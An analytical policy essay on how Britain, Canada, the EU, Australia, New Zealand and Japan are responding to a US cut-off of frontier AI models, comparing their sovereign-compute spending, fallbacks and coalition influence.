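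Lord Tarassenko, who declared an interest as an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed something closer to a fallback, a British model that the national AI institute could train for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model at that price would be far from the frontier, but it might keep routine services going. The minister promised only to raise the idea with her department. Britain is also expanding its public computing power, but its new £36 million supercomputer, Zenith, is mainly for research in health, energy and the environment, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

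The day after the shutdown, Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The model had been public for only a few days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it. A shutdown a year after release would do much more damage.

### Britain as an "honest broker"

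Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain could lead an international effort on AI standards. According to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, he cited close ties with the United States, an improving relationship with the EU, and decent relations with China and India. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards".

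Britain has some advantages as a broker. It has no leading developer of its own to protect, and AISI has tested models from several competing companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Britain the best nation to lead on global regulation, NDTV Profit reports, although Microsoft has a partnership with AISI.

Britain's main asset, early access to frontier models, depends on American consent. Around the time of the speech, Burnham's office said officials had told AI leaders that they expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Two days after the speech, the White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public. Trump had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. As chair, Britain can set the G20's agenda, but the G20 works by consensus and cannot adopt principles that the United States rejects.

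AISI's access has since improved. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Other countries might still wonder whether AISI would publish findings that embarrassed the White House. But AISI published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, only days after the request became public, which is some evidence of independence.

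Britain also has competition from Norway and Finland, which launched their own initiative for international control of AI the day before Burnham spoke. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that more than 20 countries joined, including Germany and Canada. Joining did not require a testing institute with privileged access.

Britain could plausibly broker common rules on reporting security incidents long before it could broker limits on what developers may release. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report such incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Butcher writes that the British government planned to tighten similar rules for companies that run critical infrastructure.

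### What Canada said and funded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had warned of this danger eight days before the cut-off, at the launch of the national AI strategy on 4 June. He said that Canada was "highly dependent on foreign suppliers" for AI infrastructure and lacked the leverage to push back, according to Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk*. The law firm Blakes summarises the strategy as "build-partner-buy", meaning that Canada builds infrastructure under its own control where it can, works with trusted allies, and buys existing products.

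Carney reacted mildly in June. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canadians would be wrong if they did not "build out and diversify".

The largest sums came in the autumn. On 29 October the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to buy a stake in Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) calls this a commercial investment and lists Nvidia among the private investors. In the federal budget a week later, the government promised Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). That would be ample for running existing models, but it would not keep Canada at the frontier, because it is a tenth of what Belfield expected one leading training run to need by 2030.

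Much of Canada's AI plan remains unsettled. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in a BetaKit Q&A that the government had not decided exactly how to finance the computing capacity. The government has also not disclosed the terms of its deal with Cohere. An extra C$1 billion for large research and development projects, in AI and other sectors, does not start until 2028–29.

The cut-off probably sped up this spending rather than caused it. Canada had planned sovereign data centres in its previous budget, and the June strategy already included C$700 million for a fund that helps companies obtain computing power, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*. The strategy also makes a fallback more important because it aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. If most of them choose American models, a cut-off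 would affect about five times as many firms.

Cohere gives Canada a domestic supplier whose models could keep running on Canadian machines even if the United States ordered American suppliers to cut off access, though those machines would probably contain Nvidia chips. Canada has therefore funded one of the clearest fallbacks of any ally without signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Its strained relationship with Washington may well explain both decisions.

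### What the EU said and funded

At the G7 summit five days after the cut-off, European leaders mostly asked for access. The National reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest that Europeans could safely use the best models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries but added that Europe had to catch up.

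President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous, but called the directive "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He asked Washington not to keep the best AI to itself, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would "face digital colonization".

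Citing the loss of Anthropic's models, France also announced that it would replace software from the American data analytics company Palantir with a French alternative, Tom's Hardware reports. This is a more direct response to the June directive than most of the new spending. The EU's technological sovereignty package came out earlier that month, before the directive. Germany later promised €100 million, alongside C$150 million from Canada, to LawZero, a Montréal laboratory that researches safe AI but does not supply a substitute for Fable.

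The EU is investing mainly in computing power. Brookings expects the first AI gigafactory to open around mid-2028. If Europeans lost access to American models before then, they would have to rely on existing data centres, open-weight models and products from companies such as France's Mistral. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described a general anxiety and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is". That seems a fair description of the EU's strategy, which has money and political support but no working replacement for the best American models.

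### Australia and the call for priority access

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, focuses on attracting data centres, spreading the use of AI and managing its risks. The government also committed A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute. That is enough to pay for testers but not for a national fallback, and the institute will need developers to supply models, as the UK's AISI does.

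Anthropic says it wants to train its Claude models in Australia, according to HeadTopics. Training centres can be far from large cities, which suits a country with plenty of land. Hosting one would give Australia investment and some bargaining power with Anthropic, but no right to use the models.

The bid may also affect Australian law. In October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training, and compensation for copyright holders remains unresolved. A company deciding where to spend billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to press for a more favourable rule.

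In November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, said Australia should get priority access to the most capable American AI tools. She thought the Trump administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes partners, and called for a unified "Western stack" of software. She is a useful ally for Australia, and may be able to find support in both parties because she has worked on AI legislation with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. But she cannot commit the administration, and she sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while the Foreign Affairs Committee is mainly responsible for export controls.

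A shared stack could also make Australia more vulnerable. If banks, hospitals and ministries all adopted it, one order from the US government would disrupt more of the country. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, wants the United States to spread the risk by building infrastructure in trusted countries. That would protect against the failure of a site in America, but not against a US government order.

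The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that governments and firms will need to treat dependence on AI as a strategic risk. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points to an older tension between integrating with allies and keeping national control. Marking a secret "Australian Eyes Only" does not settle who controls an AI system built using that secret.

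### New Zealand and Japan

New Zealand's 2025 strategy openly favours adopting AI from abroad over developing large models at home. This is sensible for a country of about five million people, and many of the productivity gains it hopes for do not need a frontier model. But the strategy includes no national reserve of models or computing power. New Zealand lost access in June along with the other Five Eyes partners, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The government could close much of the gap cheaply by storing open-weight models and keeping enough machines to run them for essential services.

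Japan has much larger ambitions than New Zealand. In 2024 its government promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, and the AI plan its cabinet adopted in December 2025 covers domestic development as well as wider use. Japan would have more to fall back on, but its newest projects, such as Noetra and Sakana's Fugu, still rely on American chips or models. Japan did not get an exemption in June, despite its place in Pax Silica and its chipmaking materials.

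### What membership can add

Early warning is perhaps the clearest benefit. After AISI tested Mythos, British officials advised companies and regulators on how to prepare, and the minister told the Lords that many basic precautions make such models less effective. This knowledge stays useful after access ends, so it makes a strategy more credible even by the strict definition. It can also help other countries. In April, Kendall said many of them wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

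Shared defence could help in a similar way. Burnham announced in September that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure (*UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN*, 2026). If American agencies used a restricted model to find flaws in British systems, Britain would gain protection without access to the model. The partnership was still in development, so its value is hard to judge.

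Investment helps if it leaves behind something the country can use on its own, such as a data centre where local staff can run other models.

Membership may also give allies some influence. The best evidence is that Britain got AISI's access restored, although AISI's expertise may have mattered as much as Britain's place in any coalition. The other Five Eyes partners are not known to have obtained anything comparable. Still, staying outside a coalition would have been no safer, since the June directive covered everyone.

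### What membership can take away

The main danger is that ministers overestimate how much membership protects their country. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent yearly chance of losing $200 million meant an expected loss of $60 million a year, so a fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth buying at $40 million a year. If ministers believe that membership has cut the chance to 10 per cent, they will put the expected loss at $20 million and may cancel the fallback. If the chance is still 30 per cent, cancelling saves $40 million a year but exposes the country to an expected loss of $60 million a year.

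There is little sign yet that membership has led governments to neglect national capacity. Britain, Japan and the EU have joined Pax Silica while spending heavily on their own industries. New Zealand looks more like a case of neglect, but its small size is a simpler explanation than membership.

Pressure on domestic regulation is harder to measure. In the Lords debate, a peer asked the government to give AISI legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister preferred to leave AI to existing regulators in each sector. There is no evidence that fear of the US government's reaction determined this position, but a government that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to compel them. Britain's planned reporting rules apply to companies that operate critical infrastructure, so the rules are less likely to provoke a dispute with American developers.

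Canada, which is outside Pax Silica, is considering a Technology Stability Board to assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control, according to BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?*. The board is only an idea so far, and the EU joined Pax Silica while insisting on its freedom to regulate, so Canada's example is only weak evidence that countries regulate more freely outside the coalition.

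### The effect on American AI exports

The United States wants allies to adopt American AI, partly to keep them from building on Chinese technology. Macron warned at the G7 that American AI companies could lose value if access could be cut off suddenly. Alex Stamos, an American security expert, said that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Some of these companies were American, so the directive also damaged trust at home.

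Usage figures suggest, but do not show, that the June cut-off drove customers away. Since February, Chinese models have handled more than 30 per cent of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, a service for choosing between models, according to ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026). The average over the previous year was 11 per cent. The rise began four months before the cut-off, and low prices probably explain much of it. Firms that use OpenRouter are also probably more willing than most to switch models.

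Chinese models may not remain available as an alternative either. ASPI describes talks between Chinese officials and leading AI companies about restricting foreign access to advanced models, including open-weight ones. If the talks led to a ban, allies would have to rely on the copies they had already stored. American exporters would then face less competition, even if their customers trusted them no more than before.

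So far, allies have looked for alternatives to American models without leaving the coalition. The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration 11 days after losing access to the models, and Nvidia invested in Cohere, the company Canada hopes will reduce its dependence on American AI. Unreliable access may therefore hurt American model developers more than American chipmakers.

Good fallbacks among allies could help American exports, because an ally that can cope with losing access to an American model can more safely use it for important work. The drawback for Washington is that a threat to withdraw the model would then carry less weight.

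### The four answers compared

| Strategy | Models it assumes | Who can withdraw them | Funded fallback | Influence from membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mostly American | Developers and the US government | £1.6 billion for companies and hardware, but no national model for public services | Regained early testing, with no guarantee that it will last |
| Canada | American models alongside Cohere's | Developers and the US government for American models; Cohere for its own hosted services | Up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere; 500 megawatts promised, with financing undecided | A voice in the Five Eyes and G7, but not in Pax Silica |
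| Australia | Mostly American | Developers and the US government | A$29.9 million for testing and safety, but no national model | Support from a member of Congress, but no promise from the administration |
| New Zealand | Foreign, mostly American | Developers and the US government | No national reserve of models or computing power | Five Eyes meetings, but little to bargain with |
| Japan | American and Japanese | Developers and the US government for American models; Japanese companies for their own hosted services | More than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, though new projects need American chips | A founding place in Pax Silica and scarce materials, but no exemption in June |
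| European Union | American and European | Developers and the US government for American models; European companies for their own hosted services | At most €10 billion of public money for gigafactories, the first expected around mid-2028 | A large market and a planned technology dialogue, but no exemption in June |
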